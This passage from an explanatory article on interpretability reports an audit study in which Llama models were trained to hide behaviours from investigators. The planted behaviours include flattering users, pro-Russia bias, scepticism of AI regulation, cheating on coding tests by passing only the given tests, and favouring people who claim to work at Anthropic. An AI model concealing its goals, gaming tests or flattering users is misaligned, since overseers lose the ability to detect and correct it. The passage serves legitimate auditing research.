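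The researchers also used labelled testing on three concepts, including the Alberti bass, an accompaniment of broken chords that is common in Mozart. It pushed the network towards Mozart, as expected, but also towards Bach. The researchers suspected that the network was responding to the simple harmonies in their examples. Factorization found a pattern that wasn't among the three concepts, but they didn't test it by editing the music. For instance, they could have added runs in thirds to a Bach excerpt to see whether the network moved towards Chopin. This would be similar to the test in which adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari made a network classify it as a horse.

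### Do features help investigators audit a language model?

Audits provide a more direct comparison, because researchers can plant a behaviour in a model and count how often investigators find it with and without a tool. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, did this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and trained it further to make it less likely to disclose that behaviour.

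The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

The autoencoder tool used activations from 50 general questions. It listed the strongest features at each word and dropped the positions where those features seemed unrelated. Overall, it gave little benefit. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use the audited model's internals. That tool had another language model write many different openings for the audited model to continue as plain text.

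The autoencoder did help in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation:

| Tool | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Starting the model's answers for it | 15 |
| Plain-text continuation | 15 |

An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words. For the last two tools, another model wrote the prompts. Features for AI governance and for criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy, where it found the bias. In this case, unsupervised features pointed to an unknown behaviour, but the researchers selected this example from 56 models, and three other tools worked better.

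In another case, the autoencoder found a relevant feature, but the investigator failed to use it. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The feature responded to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which suggested the topic but didn't reveal the cheating. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating.

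The design of the tool may explain some of the poor results. The autoencoder was a public one for the ordinary Llama model, so its dictionary may have had no feature for a newly planted behaviour. General questions also wouldn't trigger a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. For example, one model gave purely positive feedback, but only to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the tools that used the model's activations helped to expose this behaviour. It did help to have the model write the user's messages, because in some of them the user claimed to work at Anthropic.

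Sheshadri and colleagues also point to a simpler way to use activations, which is to compare them before and after the extra training. In earlier research, an investigator that made this comparison identified the subject of the training much more accurately than one that could only ask questions. The comparison needs no dictionary, but it requires access to the original model.

Tests on planted behaviours may not show how well these tools work on real ones. Narrow training can leave obvious traces in the activations, which would make an audit too easy, but it can also damage the model in ways that make an audit harder. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 small models with harmless planted quirks, using the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations directly into words. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly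 the logit lens revealed its quirk (correlation 0.76). If the same is true of sparse autoencoders, testing them on damaged models would underestimate how well they work.
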